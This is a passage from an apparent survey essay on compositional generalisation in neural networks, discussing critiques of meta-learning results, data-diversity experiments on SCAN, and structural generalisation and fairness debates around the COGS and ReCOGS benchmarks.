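Two groups of critics have argued that the network is less systematic than a perfect score on ten items suggests. Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the 14 study items, generated 100 random test strings and tested the network on each string under every pairing of words with colours. They used a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained without the imitated human errors. This version got 51 strings right under every pairing and 25 under none.

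The network correctly answered "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", an item in the original test. When the first word was changed to "dax", it gave the intended answer for only 46% of pairings, or 70% if an answer based on another way of grouping the words is also accepted. The colour of "zup" should make no difference, but accuracy was 62% when it was green and 16% when it was yellow. When Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled the order of the study items, as Lake had suggested, the 46% rose to 64%.

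They also changed the meaning of "fep" from three repetitions to other numbers. In the practice episodes, functions had always produced between two and eight circles. The network could not learn to repeat a circle nine times or only once, and a limit on output length cannot explain the second failure. A network retrained without any rules of length four could not reliably learn to repeat something four times.

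The other critique, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, looked at the 200 episodes that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check training. Ignoring the particular words and colours, 179 of them reuse a set of function rules that also occurs in the training episodes, so the network could have done well by recognising familiar sets. This doesn't affect the coloured-circles score, since Lake and Baroni had removed relabelled copies of that grammar. The critique also found accuracies of 41%, 52% and 54% on the three worst of the 200 episodes. But the network seems to be the version trained to imitate human errors, which would not reach 100% even if it had inferred every rule.

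The new strings in Goodale and Mascarenhas's experiment are stronger evidence, but nobody has tested people on them. People made mistakes on the original ten strings, so they might find some of the new ones hard too. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would not fail in the same ways as the models, and it is hard to imagine someone who can learn to repeat a circle three times or five times but not four.

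The closest thing to a published reply is a more general argument by Irie and Lake (2024). In *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, they argue that ordinary training doesn't give a network an incentive to become systematic or a chance to practise, and that this has led researchers to "underestimate" what networks can do. They accept that meta-learning remains tied to the kinds of problem in its training, and call generalisation across different kinds of problem an open challenge.

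They claim that synthetic benchmarks underestimate what an architecture can learn from suitable data. MLC supports this claim, but a standard Transformer still learns little from SCAN's training set without the shuffling.

### Modifiers in new positions

The experiments so far mostly concern lexical generalisation. COGS also tests structural generalisation. In one case, phrases such as "the cat on the mat" appear only as objects in training and as subjects in the test. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) objected that a learner could reasonably conclude from this training data that modifiers belong only in objects. Kim and Smolensky (2024), in *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language*, tested what people conclude from similar data.

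The invented language had eight words: five nouns for shapes, two verbs and one adjective. Sentences put the verb first and the adjective after its noun, unlike in English. Adult English speakers watched short videos, such as one of a shape hitting another, and learned to describe them from 20 examples. In those examples, the adjective modified only the object of a sentence, but some test videos required it on the subject.

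In the first experiment, the adjective meant "blue". Participants put it on the subject in 88% of the answers that called for it. But English allows blue things to be subjects, so they could have been relying on their own language. In the second experiment, the adjective meant that a shape had cracked as a result of the collision. English can express such a result with an adjective for the object, as in "wiped the table clean", but not for the subject, so participants relying on English would avoid the new structure. They still produced it in 68% of cases. About half did so every time, and only seven of 55 never did.

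Both percentages cover only the people who could reproduce every training sentence (38% of participants in the first experiment and 49% in the second). Kim and Smolensky used adjectives in place of COGS's prepositional phrases, because only 10% of people in their pilot studies could learn a language with prepositional phrases. Their evidence about COGS is therefore indirect.

Kim and Smolensky conclude that the test is fair for anyone interested in human-like generalisation, because people prefer one rule even though the data fit both. This seems a good reply to Wu and colleagues, and it applies equally to the jump split. The results are less helpful for setting a pass mark. People in the second experiment left out the new structure or got it wrong about a third of the time, so a model that did the same would be behaving much like them. The models that score 0% on such tests are still far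 from human performance.

### A lifetime of language

The adults in all these experiments had decades of practice with language, while the networks started from random weights. Invented words remove the help that people get from knowing "twice", but not more general expectations, such as that a word keeps its meaning from one sentence to the next. People also know what kind of situation they are in. Lake and colleagues conjectured that participants relied less on "new word, new colour" when more colours were available because they were reasoning about what the experimenters wanted. Irie and Lake similarly argue that people who know what problem they face can change their strategy, whereas a standard network has no information about how it will be tested.

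One way to deal with participants' prior knowledge is to make it work against them, as Kim and Smolensky did. Their second experiment shows that the preference for the new structure doesn't depend on English having the same one. The rate was 68%, down from 88% in the first experiment. This may mean that English had helped in the first experiment, but the meaning "cracked" may also be harder to learn. Either way, the participants still knew a language with adjectives and subjects.

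Another answer is to give the network prior experience too. After 100,000 practice episodes, a standard Transformer did as well as people on the original test, which suggests that much of the gap between people and the LSTMs came from differences in experience. But the Transformer practised on the same kind of puzzle as the test, whereas the participants had probably never seen such a puzzle before and spent an average of 23 minutes on it. GPT-4, a 2023 language model trained on far more text than any person has read, got only 58% on the task, so broad experience alone was not enough for it.

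*Is human compositionality meta-learned?* (Russin, McGrath and colleagues, 2024) takes up the open question of whether people acquire their systematicity through something like meta-learning. Lake and Baroni do not claim that children work through thousands of invented grammars, but they point out that children get better at learning words as they grow, and that preschool children seem able to combine functions in ways that infants can't. If practice explains this, then comparing adults with untrained networks confuses a difference in learning history with a difference in kind. The direct test would be to train a network on roughly what a child experiences, including millions of words rather than the trillions that language models get, and then give it the coloured circles. Irie and Lake knew of no successful meta-learning model trained this way.

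## Changing the training data: more verbs in SCAN

Patel and colleagues tried a simpler approach than meta-learning, which trains a network on thousands of other small languages. SCAN's jump split has only three example verbs, so they added more verbs to the training set and changed as little else as they could.

### Adding invented verbs

Their experiment on SCAN works like this:

1. Add new verbs to the language, such as "swim" and "clap". Each has its own action and takes every modifier that "walk" takes.
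2. Draw random commands from the enlarged language, with an equal share for each example verb, and throw away every longer command that contains "jump".
3. Add the one-word command for each verb. "Jump" therefore appears once, on its own, paired with JUMP.
4. Keep the total no larger than SCAN's original training set. Commands with the new verbs replace some of those with "walk", "look" and "run".
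5. Train LSTMs and Transformers from scratch on the result, and test them on the original 7,706 "jump" commands.

Step 4 rules out the simplest explanation for any gain, which is that networks do better with more data. Auersperger and Pecina had already passed the jump split using 75 invented words, but they also changed the attention mechanism, whereas Patel and colleagues kept the architectures the same.

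Accuracy rose with the number of verbs for both architectures and became nearly perfect with enough of them. The Transformer did about as well as two networks designed for the task, CGPS and the equivariant network of Gordon and colleagues, and better than a third, by Russin and colleagues.

Two further checks suggest that the result does not depend on the details of "jump". In the first, Patel and colleagues took a training set with 100 example verbs and added one-word commands for nine more isolated verbs. They then put each of the ten isolated verbs into every test command, 77,060 commands in all, and their best Transformer got 94.5% right. In the second, they replaced the one-word command "jump" with a single longer command, such as "jump thrice and look". Accuracy stayed near zero with SCAN's three example verbs but was nearly perfect with 100, so the network could also learn a verb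 from one use in context.

Adding colour words to the coloured-circles task also raised accuracy, but this evidence is weaker. The task has only 14 training items, so Patel and colleagues could not add words without also enlarging the training set. They left out the two test items that need longer answers and tested on the other eight.

### How many verbs are enough?

Jiang, Zhou and Bansal (2022) independently found much the same thing in *Mutual Exclusivity Training and Primitive Augmentation to Induce Compositionality*, and their results include training sets with only a few new verbs. They copied the example verbs under new names, so "walk left twice" also produced "walk0 left twice", with the action WALK0. Unlike Patel and colleagues, they added these commands to the original ones, so their training sets grew. The table gives mean accuracy over five runs on a tenth of the "jump" test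 commands, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| New verbs | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% (1.7) | 0.7% (0.3) |
| 3 | 21.7% (15.3) | 0.7% (0.2) |
| 6 | 77.2% (16.6) | 0.9% (0.3) |
| 9 | 77.6% (15.8) | 0.8% (0.3) |
| 12 | 55.9% (8.2) | 1.2% (0.3) |
| 15 | 62.8% (15.6) | 3.3% (2.0) |

Adding six new verbs to the training data raised the Transformer's score from almost nothing to 77%. The later dip is hard to interpret because runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights, had very different scores. Jiang and colleagues also used this tenth of the test commands to pick the best version of each model, the kind of tuning Keysers and colleagues had objected to.

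A year later, Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023) extended the copying in *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*. A Transformer scored 99.68% on the jump split with 20 copies of each verb and 99.93% with 200.

The LSTM hardly improved in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. Patel and colleagues' LSTMs did improve, in experiments that included training sets with 100 verbs, so LSTMs seem to need much more variety than Transformers before they treat "jump" as a verb. But Transformers do not generalise better to every kind of new combination. On the around right split, where the new combination involves a direction, copying words raised the LSTM's accuracy to 97.7% and the Transformer's only to 84.5%.

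### Variety, volume and skew

In most datasets, more verbs come with more commands, so Patel and colleagues varied the number of verbs and the number of commands per verb independently. The more verbs there were, the fewer commands the Transformer needed in total. It did well with about 2,000 commands, less than a fifth of SCAN's original training set.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the around right split. Their Transformer scored 19.9% on the original data and 73.0% with two copies of each word. They then made 20 copies of each word but kept only as many commands as in the two-copy set, and accuracy rose to 96.1%. Using all the commands from the 20 copies added only three more points, so most of the improvement came from the variety of words rather than the number of commands.

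*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports a similar result for images, where a sufficiently diverse training set enables a network to recognise new combinations of familiar concepts but more training images alone do not.

Patel and colleagues also concluded that an extra verb helps only if it occurs in several longer commands. In the experiments above, every example verb got an equal share of the commands. When the number of commands per verb instead grew steadily from one verb to the next (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), the models still generalised well. They struggled with a heavily skewed set, in which 10% of the verbs had 500 longer commands each, 30% had ten each and the remaining 60% had just one.

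This complicates the step from SCAN to natural language. Real text has far more verbs than SCAN, but its word frequencies are also heavily skewed, with a few very common words and many rare ones, so the skewed set is more realistic in that respect. In a large enough corpus even a rare verb appears many times, so the result does not show that networks would fail on real text, but it does mean that their success cannot be predicted from the number of verbs alone.

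The gains were also much smaller on real questions. Zhou and colleagues tested Transformers on GeoQuery, which has 880 human-written questions about US geography, each paired with a formal query. On its harder split, copying place names raised accuracy from 42.4% to at most 47.9%. Making 20 copies of each name while limiting the number of examples gave lower accuracy (43.6%) than making two copies (45.9%), which fits the finding that each new word needs several examples. Zhou and colleagues note that new words are not the only difficulty in GeoQuery.

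Their experiments on an enlarged version of SCAN show that a large vocabulary isn't enough either. All of its training sets had 200 verbs, and commands could join any number of phrases with "and" and "after". When training commands could be up to 500 words long, the Transformer got only 16.7% of a jump test right. When the limit was 62 words, it got 47.3%. Zhou and colleagues think that short commands make it easier to infer what each word contributes. Longer training commands helped on a length test, in which the test commands were up to twice as long as any in training. Accuracy was over 80% when training commands could be up to 250 words long and about 15% when the limit was 62.

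Finally, Patel and colleagues varied the size of their Transformers, retuning the other settings each time, and found that larger networks generally did worse on the jump split, although every size was nearly perfect on the random split. They suggest that a larger network can memorise a small training set. Adding verbs made the larger networks less prone to this. So the low scores on the original split depend partly on the network size that experimenters chose, and a fair comparison of architectures would have to vary the size of each.

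### What more verbs change inside the network

Lake and Baroni had found that their failing network represented "jump" very differently from "walk", "look" and "run". Patel and colleagues therefore compared the verbs' embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that a network learns for each word. As they added example verbs to the training data, the embedding of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs by three measures of distance. The network's later layers are likely to treat words with similar embeddings alike.

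Zhou and colleagues saw the same change when they measured each embedding's position along the direction in which the whole vocabulary varies most. With the original training set, "jump" was at −0.84 and the other three verbs were between 0.02 and 0.75. With 20 copies of each verb, all four were between 0.41 and 0.75.

These measurements do not explain the change, and Patel and colleagues left its deeper causes, such as the dynamics of training, outside their study. Jiang and colleagues offer an explanation based on memorisation. In the jump split's training set, "around left" occurs only with "walk", "look", "run" and "turn", so a network can store the four results separately. With a hundred verbs, it would have to store a hundred results, while the rule "turn left and do the action, four times" would be no harder to learn. Each extra verb therefore favours learning the rule over memorising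 the results.

Their error analysis fits this account. Given "jump left twice", a Transformer trained on the original split sometimes wrote LTURN WALK LTURN WALK, which is the right pattern with the wrong verb. Such errors made up about 23% of its answers on the test set, and another 74% had the wrong pattern. With 15 new verbs, wrong-verb errors fell to 0.5% and wrong patterns to 36%. In about 80% of test commands, the original Transformer left out JUMP and repeated an output from its training set. It had not learned the stand-alone rule, because a learner that followed that rule would at least write JUMP.

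Patel and colleagues' transfer test asks whether a network that has learned the general rules keeps them. They first trained a Transformer on commands with 50 example verbs and 200 examples of each. Then they fine-tuned it, which means that they continued the training on another dataset, in this case SCAN's original jump split. They did this in two ways:

- When they allowed all the weights to change, the Transformer did very poorly on the "jump" commands.
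- When they froze the encoder and decoder and allowed only the embeddings and the output layer to change, it scored nearly perfectly.

Patel and colleagues suggest that the frozen network has an easier task, because it only has to match the embeddings of the new verbs to those of the 50 it has already learned. The frozen weights contain the rules for "twice" and "around", which apply to any word that the network represents as a verb.

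In the unfrozen case, the Transformer started from weights that already contained the right rules, and those rules fit SCAN's training data perfectly. Further training on three verbs still led it to a solution that did not extend to "jump". The original failure is therefore hard to attribute to a lack of capacity, since the same network can represent the general solution. Training on data with so little variety does not keep the network at that solution.

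### Does the extra data give the answer away?

The claim that a network has generalised depends on whether "jump" is still isolated after the changes to the training set.

Some methods fail this requirement. GECA, an earlier technique, swaps fragments that occur in similar contexts, which adds longer "jump" commands to the training set. A Transformer trained this way scores 87% on the jump split. When Jiang and colleagues added another isolated verb, "dax", to the same augmented data, the Transformer got only 6.3% of the longer "dax" commands right. It had learned about "jump" from the extra commands but not how to treat a new verb. Training with Jiang and colleagues' invented verbs instead gave scores of 63.7% for "jump" and 65.4% for "dax".

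In *From SCAN to Real Data*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained networks on all of SCAN and added 40 new input words, ten for each ordinary verb. "Jump_0", for example, maps to the action JUMP, just as "jump" does. Each new word appeared in a single training example. Recurrent, convolutional and Transformer networks all got more than 96% of the new combinations right, which Shi and colleagues took as evidence that neural networks can generalise systematically.

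Patel and colleagues objected that this is not the same task, because the network sees the action JUMP in thousands of longer outputs. To show how much this matters, they made "jump" mean WALK in the original jump split and changed nothing else. The word "jump" still occurred only once in training, but its action was now familiar from other commands, and a Transformer scored nearly perfectly. The "turn left" split is easier for the same reason. The networks therefore seem to struggle mainly with actions they have never had to place in a longer output, and less with unfamiliar input words.

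Patel and colleagues' own training sets meet the requirement, since JUMP occurs in only one training example. But the success of networks trained on these sets raises a question about one defence of the original networks. According to this defence, a learner that assumes SCAN's training set is a fair sample has good reason to treat "jump" as special, because longer "jump" commands make up about 37% of SCAN but none of that training set.

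A rough calculation, which does not come from any of these papers, gives the share for a language with 100 example verbs and "jump":

- The 101 verbs and "turn" make 713 phrases, or 2,139 with "twice" and "thrice".
- Joining them with "and" and "after" gives 2,139 + 2 × 2,139² = 9,152,781 commands.
- About 179,000 of these are longer commands with "jump", which is 1.95%.
- A random training set of 13,204 would contain about 258 of them. The chance of getting none is smaller than one in 10^100.

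So the absence of "jump" is less striking with 100 verbs, but a learner that assumes its training data is a fair sample would still find it overwhelming evidence that "jump" is special, and would fail the test. The Transformers passed, so they clearly do not reason this way, and it is doubtful that such reasoning explains why networks trained on three verbs fail. The defence shows that the stand-alone rule is a reasonable reading of SCAN's data, but it doesn't describe what the networks are doing.

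### Constructions as well as words

All of these experiments add words. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, extended the idea to constructions. They define the type diversity of a grammatical type as the number of different constructors that build phrases of that type, where a constructor is a single word or a rule for combining phrases. The same rule builds "a cat" and "the mice", so they count as one constructor of noun phrases, while "a cat on a mat" counts as another. Adding sentences about dogs and horses leaves the type diversity of noun phrases unchanged, but adding "a cat that slept" increases it. By this definition, Patel and colleagues increased the type diversity of verbs.

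Moisio and colleagues hypothesise that a network generalises to a new member of a type when its training set contains enough other members of that type. To test this, they rebuilt SCAN with three types at different levels. For each type, they held out one member except for a single training example and added varying numbers of invented members.

| Type | Held-out member | Its only training example | Members added |
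|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | "jump" | "jump" | 0, 10, 30, 60 or 90 |
| Pattern for a verb and a direction | "opposite" | "walk opposite right" | 0, 1, 10, 30, 60 or 90 |
| Order of three phrases | "vp2vp3vp1" | "vp2vp3vp1 walk look run" | 0, 4, 8 or 16 |

An invented pattern might be "avaa", so that "walk avaa left" means turn left, walk, and turn left twice more. Words of the third type replace "twice" and "thrice", and each puts three phrases in a particular order. For example, "vp2vp3vp1 walk look run" means look, run and then walk.

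Every combination of the added numbers gives 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 training sets. Moisio and colleagues kept these at about the same size, except for the one with nothing added. They trained a Transformer of about a million weights on each set with 14 random seeds, for a total of 1,680 networks.

For each of the three types, accuracy was around 0–3% when the type had little diversity and rose to between 60% and 90% when it had a lot. The curves for the two kinds of construction looked much like the curve for verbs. Earlier researchers had concluded that structural generalisation is harder for Transformers than lexical generalisation. Moisio and colleagues argue that they reached this conclusion because their datasets had many words and few constructions.

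Moisio and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is limited because every construction in their SCAN variants has its own signal word, such as "opposite" or "avaa", whereas in English a phrase like "on the mat" can begin with any of several prepositions. A network may therefore be able to treat a SCAN construction almost like a single word. They also ran experiments on COGS and a related dataset, where the constructions are closer to English.

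Diversity of one type also affected accuracy on the others. With only ten added verbs, accuracy on "jump" rose from 3% to 14% as the number of added patterns went from 0 to 90. With 90 added verbs, the same change lowered it from 93% to 76%. Moisio and colleagues attribute the drop to the fixed size of the training sets, since more patterns leave fewer examples of each. Some additions also helped more than others. Accuracy on "opposite" stopped improving after about 60 added patterns, perhaps because "opposite" produces three actions and the training data already included every possible new three-action pattern by then.

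Their results also conflict with Keysers and colleagues' earlier finding that accuracy on CFQ falls as compound divergence, the difference between the combinations in training and test, increases. In Moisio and colleagues' SCAN variants, accuracy rose with compound divergence, with correlations of 0.94 for verbs, 0.96 for patterns and 0.89 for phrase orders. Divergence grows in these variants because the test set stays the same while invented words fill more of the training set, so the combinations in the test make up a smaller share of the training data. Accuracy rises too because the test commands are no newer than before and the network has more evidence about how to handle them.

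Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence is too vague to be a general measure of how hard a test is. This is right for comparisons between training sets with different vocabularies, but it weakens the finding on CFQ less. Keysers and colleagues kept the divergence of the basic elements at or below 0.02, so their result holds for splits in which training and test use the same elements at similar rates. The SCAN variants do not meet that condition, because the divergence of their basic elements also rises with every added word.

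### A weak bias or an underestimated one?

Patel and colleagues' main inference is sound. The stand-alone rule still fits a training set with 100 example verbs, so a network that learns the verb rule instead must have some of the right inductive bias. This contradicts the view that standard networks lack it altogether.

A critic can accept all this and still reject the word "underestimate". If a standard Transformer needs six or more extra verbs to reach a conclusion that several specialised networks reach with SCAN's own three, then its bias is weak, and the original score accurately reflected that. Patel and colleagues concede in a footnote that the bias "is not as strong as that of specialized architectures".

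The variation between runs supports the critic. Patel and colleagues' LSTMs and Transformers scored very differently depending on the random seed when there were few example verbs, and the differences shrank with more verbs. If the starting weights can decide whether a network learns the verb rule, the architecture does not favour that rule strongly. Accuracy also tends to level off below 100%, which Moisio and colleagues take as a sign that diversity alone does not make Transformers fully systematic. Lake and Baroni had similarly criticised their own LSTM, whose accuracy rose only gradually as they added longer "jump" commands.

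Some of the specialised networks are given a list of interchangeable words, which the standard ones are not. Adding verbs to the training data may give standard networks similar help, since the experimenter has to know which words are verbs. Zhou and colleagues tested a method that doesn't need this knowledge. They copied the entire vocabulary 200 times, including words like "around" and "twice", and rewrote the whole training set in each copy, so that "walk left twice" also appeared as "walk2 left2 twice2". Nothing in this procedure indicates which words are alike, and no copy contains "around right". A Transformer trained on this data scored 95.5% on the around right split, compared with 19.9% without the copies, so the preference for the general rule must come largely from the network and its training procedure.

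The critic is therefore right about the score, and Patel and colleagues are right about the conclusion that many researchers drew from it. With three example verbs, the Transformer and the LSTM both score near zero in Jiang and colleagues' table. Six more verbs raise the Transformer to 77% but leave the LSTM at 1%. A benchmark that used only the three-verb training set would not show this difference.

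## COGS: are new sentence structures harder, or was the test unfair?

Extra verbs in SCAN's training data help a network use a new verb, but the same remedy may not work for a new sentence structure. Most of the evidence on structures comes from COGS, a benchmark that pairs English sentences with logical forms. Meta-learning raised the lexical scores on COGS but left the structural ones at zero. Kim and Linzen (2020) introduced COGS because SCAN covers so little English grammar that progress on it might not carry over to natural language.

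### From sentences to logical forms

The model reads a sentence and writes its logical form, a formula that records who did what to whom. For "A girl painted the boat", the formula is:

`*boat(x_4) ; girl(x_1) AND paint.agent(x_2, x_1) AND paint.theme(x_2, x_4)`

Each number gives a word's position in the sentence, counting from zero, so `x_1` is the girl, `x_2` is the act of painting and `x_4` is the boat. The agent is whoever acts, the theme is whatever the action affects, and the asterisk marks "the".

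A program generated the COGS sentences from a grammar whose sentence types make up 70% to 80% of the sentences in five collections of real English. The training set has 24,155 examples, and the generalisation test has 21 cases with 1,000 sentences each. Eighteen of the cases are lexical. In one, "hedgehog" appears in a single training sentence, as the subject, and the test sentences use it as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog".

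The other three cases are structural. In the subject-phrase test, nouns with a prepositional phrase attached appear only as objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") and as subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned"). The other two require deeper nesting, one of prepositional phrases ("the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor") and one of clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced"). Training sentences nest at most two levels deep, and test sentences nest three to twelve levels deep.

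Kim and Linzen trained three networks from scratch. All three got 96% to 99% of new sentences right when these were of the same kinds as in training. On the 21 generalisation cases, a Transformer averaged 35%, an LSTM 32%, and an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions 16%. Scores on the lexical cases varied a lot. The Transformer scored 99% when a verb had to change from active to passive, 31% on the "hedgehog" case and 0% on some cases with names. On the structural cases no network got above 2%, and all three scored 0% on the subject-phrase test.

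More training examples of the held-out words helped only with the lexical cases. When Kim and Linzen gave each such word 100 training sentences instead of one, the Transformer's average rose to 63% and its score on the "hedgehog" case rose to 86%. Its score on the subject-phrase test, which holds out no particular word, stayed at 0%. Kim and Linzen concluded that COGS requires a stronger structural bias than Transformers and LSTMs have.

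### Parsers that build trees

Later models did much better on average, but 18 of the 21 cases are lexical, so the average hides the structural failures. In *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, Yao and Koller (2022) separated the lexical cases from the structural ones. They compared BART and T5, two pretrained sequence-to-sequence models, with two parsers that have the principle of composition built in. These parsers predict a tree of how the parts of a sentence fit together, and fixed rules then assemble the meaning by following the tree.

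| Model | Subject phrase | Nested clauses | Nested phrases | Lexical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0% | 0% | 12% | 91% |
| T5 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 97% |
| AM parser | 78% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| LeAR | 93% | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The AM parser's figures need some qualification. Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, obtained them with pretrained word representations and 100 training sentences for each held-out word. They also gave the parser the distance between words, because COGS always attaches a phrase to the nearest noun. Without this information, it scored 49% on the subject-phrase test. LeAR reached 93% with the ordinary training set.

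Logical forms might be unusually awkward outputs, so Yao and Koller also replaced them with syntax trees and with part-of-speech tags, which only label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. On subject phrases, BART scored 0% on both tasks, and T5 scored 5% on trees and 0% on tags. A program that gave each word its most frequent tag in the training set scored 92% on the tagging task. Given "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", T5 tagged "on" as a verb, which is what normally follows a subject in the training sentences.

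The failure seems to lie mainly in the decoder, the half of the network that produces the answer. Yao and Koller trained a small classifier on the output of BART's encoder, and it recovered the syntax of 85% of the sentences with subject phrases, though it had seen other such sentences in its own training. BART scored 0% on the subject-phrase test even when they gave it the correct syntax tree as input.

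When the task was to answer a question about the sentence in English, BART answered 99% of questions correctly and T5 100%. For example, when asked what was burned, they had to reply "the cake on the table". Yao and Koller point out that a shortcut, such as copying everything before the verb, would also work here. On a harder set of questions, where agreement between words determines the structure, the two models scored between 14% and 37%.

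Yao and Koller acknowledge that all their data come from one synthetic corpus and that no finite set of models can settle a claim about a whole class. A model can also have the necessary bias without using trees. Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2023), in *Compositional Generalization without Trees using Multiset Tagging and Latent Permutations*, built a model that predicts an unordered collection of output symbols for each input word and then puts all the symbols in order. It achieved high accuracy on deeper nesting and beat the other models without trees on COGS's structural tests. But this is another specialised design, so its results don't show that standard models can do the same.

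### The format of the answer

COGS scores exact matches, so an answer must reproduce even details that don't affect meaning. For example, renaming `x_4` as `x_9` throughout a formula doesn't change its meaning. In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) rewrote such details and retrained LSTMs and Transformers from scratch.

Their simplest change was to delete the "x" and the underscore from every variable. This raised the Transformer's score from 74% to 92% on a case where a name moves from subject to object. In the original training data, a comma is followed by "x" about ten times as often as by the most common name, so the network was strongly biased towards writing "x" even where it needed a name. The deletion did not significantly improve the scores on new sentence structures.

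Two of the structural tests depend heavily on sentence length. Deeper nesting makes sentences longer, so the correct answers label variables with numbers that never occur in training, and the network has had no chance to learn them. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples to make longer ones, which contain high numbers but no deeper nesting. When they added up to 3,072 of these to the training data, both networks beat the best published scores on the nesting tests.

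The subject-phrase test has a different numbering problem. In "Noah ate the cake on the plate", the cake is `x_3`, but in "The cake on the table burned" it is `x_1`. In the training set, no phrase attaches to a variable with such a low number, and no formula has the attachment as the first term after the nouns marked with an asterisk. The test requires both, and none of the model's answers put the attachment in that position. Wu and colleagues tried several additions to the training data to break these patterns.

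| Change to the training data | Example | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Some objects moved to the front | "The box in the tent Emma was lent" | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| The same, with filler words | "The box in the tent Emma was um um lent" | 20.5% | 8.7% |
| Verb phrases attached to nouns, with their own label | "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" | 24.7% | 54.9% |
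| The same, with the label that prepositional phrases have | "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" | 82.7% | 88.7% |

The first two changes alter only the order of words and the numbering. With them, a Transformer that had scored zero gets a fifth of the sentences right, so the format accounts for part of the failure.

The last two changes do more than that, as Moisio and colleagues objected. If "painting" has the same label as "on" and "in", the network can treat it as another preposition, one that does occur in subjects. The network then only has to treat "on" like "painting", which is lexical generalisation, so the 82.7% is weak evidence that it can handle new structures.

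Moisio and colleagues also doubted that the numbering explains the 24.7%. If it did, the attached verb phrases should help just as much when they occur only in subjects, because subjects are where the low numbers are. The group retrained the Transformer both ways:

- With the verb phrases in subjects and objects, it scored 32.0%, roughly reproducing the original result.
- With the verb phrases in subjects only, it scored 0.2%.

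With the shared label, the corresponding scores were 83.8% and 81.8%, as expected if "painting" counts as a preposition. Moisio and colleagues concluded that a network must see the same kind of phrase in both positions before it treats subjects and objects as interchangeable. The scores with separate labels varied widely between runs (the 32.0% had a standard deviation of 17.6 points), but a fall to almost exactly zero is hard to attribute to chance. The experiment does not cast doubt on the 20.5%, because that gain came from word order and numbering, without any new kind of phrase.

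Wu and colleagues used what they had learned to build a revised benchmark, ReCOGS. It drops the redundant symbols, includes the longer examples, the fronted objects and the filler words, and gives variables random numbers. Its scoring ignores variable names and the order of terms. The subject-phrase test was still very hard after these changes, with the LSTM scoring 13.4% and the Transformer 4.5%.

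The revision also showed that the original format had helped the networks in one respect. When Wu and colleagues restored the numbering by word position, both networks did significantly better, because they could copy a position instead of keeping track of who is who, as ReCOGS requires. An earlier version of COGS without variables gave networks even less need to keep track. It represents "A zebra needs to walk" with two unconnected mentions of a zebra, which could equally mean that one zebra needs another to walk. Wu and colleagues therefore regard the high scores on that version as partly illusory.

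### Whether the test is fair

A separate objection is that nothing in the training set tells a learner that phrases may occur in subjects. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, had already proposed a formal definition of fairness a year before COGS. It relies on a learner that does nothing but memorise:

1. The designer breaks the task into steps arranged in a tree, where each step takes the results of the steps below it.
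2. The learner receives the tree and, for every training example, the correct result of every step.
3. It stores these in a table of inputs and results for each step.
4. On a test item, it looks up one step after another. The training set is fair if this always gives the right answer.

Every step must therefore have met every input it can receive. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with formulas of the form "T ⇒ ¬F". The sign ¬ swaps true and false, ε leaves a value as it is, and ⇒ gives false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. There are eight such formulas, and these four make a fair training set:

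- T ⇒ εF
- T ⇒ ¬F
- F ⇒ ¬T
- F ⇒ εT

Together, the training formulas apply ¬ and ε to both truth values and ⇒ to all four pairs. To evaluate the unseen formula T ⇒ ¬T, the learner looks up ¬T, which is F, and then T ⇒ F, which is also F. Without T ⇒ ¬F in training, the learner would never see ¬ applied to F or ⇒ applied to two true values, and would have to guess the results.

A fair test can still be hard. Geiger and colleagues built fair tests of whether one sentence follows from another, and standard networks failed them. Only networks designed for the task scored high, and even those made some errors.

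To apply the definition to COGS, one has to decide which inputs count as the same. A table of complete meanings would fail on nearly every new sentence, so the meanings have to be grouped. Moisio and colleagues read the definition as grouping noun phrases whose logical forms have the same shape. "The hedgehog" then counts as the same kind of input as "the baby", so the lexical cases are fair. "The cake on the table" has extra terms, and training never includes a phrase of that shape in the step that joins a subject to its verb, so the test is unfair. If one grouped all noun phrases together, as grammars of English do, the test would be fair. But the subject-phrase test is meant to reveal whether a network arrives at that grouping.

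Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, defend the charge of unfairness with experiments. They compare the subject-phrase test with an easy lexical case in which some names, such as "Paula", occur in training only as single words. A Transformer trained from scratch on COGS scored 98% on the names and 0% on the phrases. Jabbar and colleagues argue that the names require one inference, that "Paula" belongs with the other names, which occur everywhere. No phrase of any kind occurs in a subject, so there is nothing comparable for the network to infer from. They changed the ReCOGS training data to test this account:

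- They gave "Paula" a logical form shaped like that of a verb. Accuracy on "Paula" as a subject fell from 92% to 3%.
- They left "Paula" alone but removed every name from subject position. Accuracy on "Paula" as a subject fell from 92% to 22%.
- They added subjects with phrases that begin with "beside", while "in" and "on" still occurred only in objects. Accuracy on the subject-phrase test rose from 4% to 87%.

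They also trained a small language model on the ReCOGS sentences alone and measured its surprisal, which is higher for words the model gives a lower probability. Prepositions averaged 0.89 inside objects and 5.35 inside subjects. A network trained on these sentences therefore not only misses out on examples of prepositional phrases inside subjects, but also learns to treat them as very unlikely.

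That conclusion is sometimes right. Jabbar and colleagues give the example of "asleep", which English allows in "the cat is asleep" but not in "the asleep cat". A learner that has seen a word or phrase in only one position may have good reason to keep it there.

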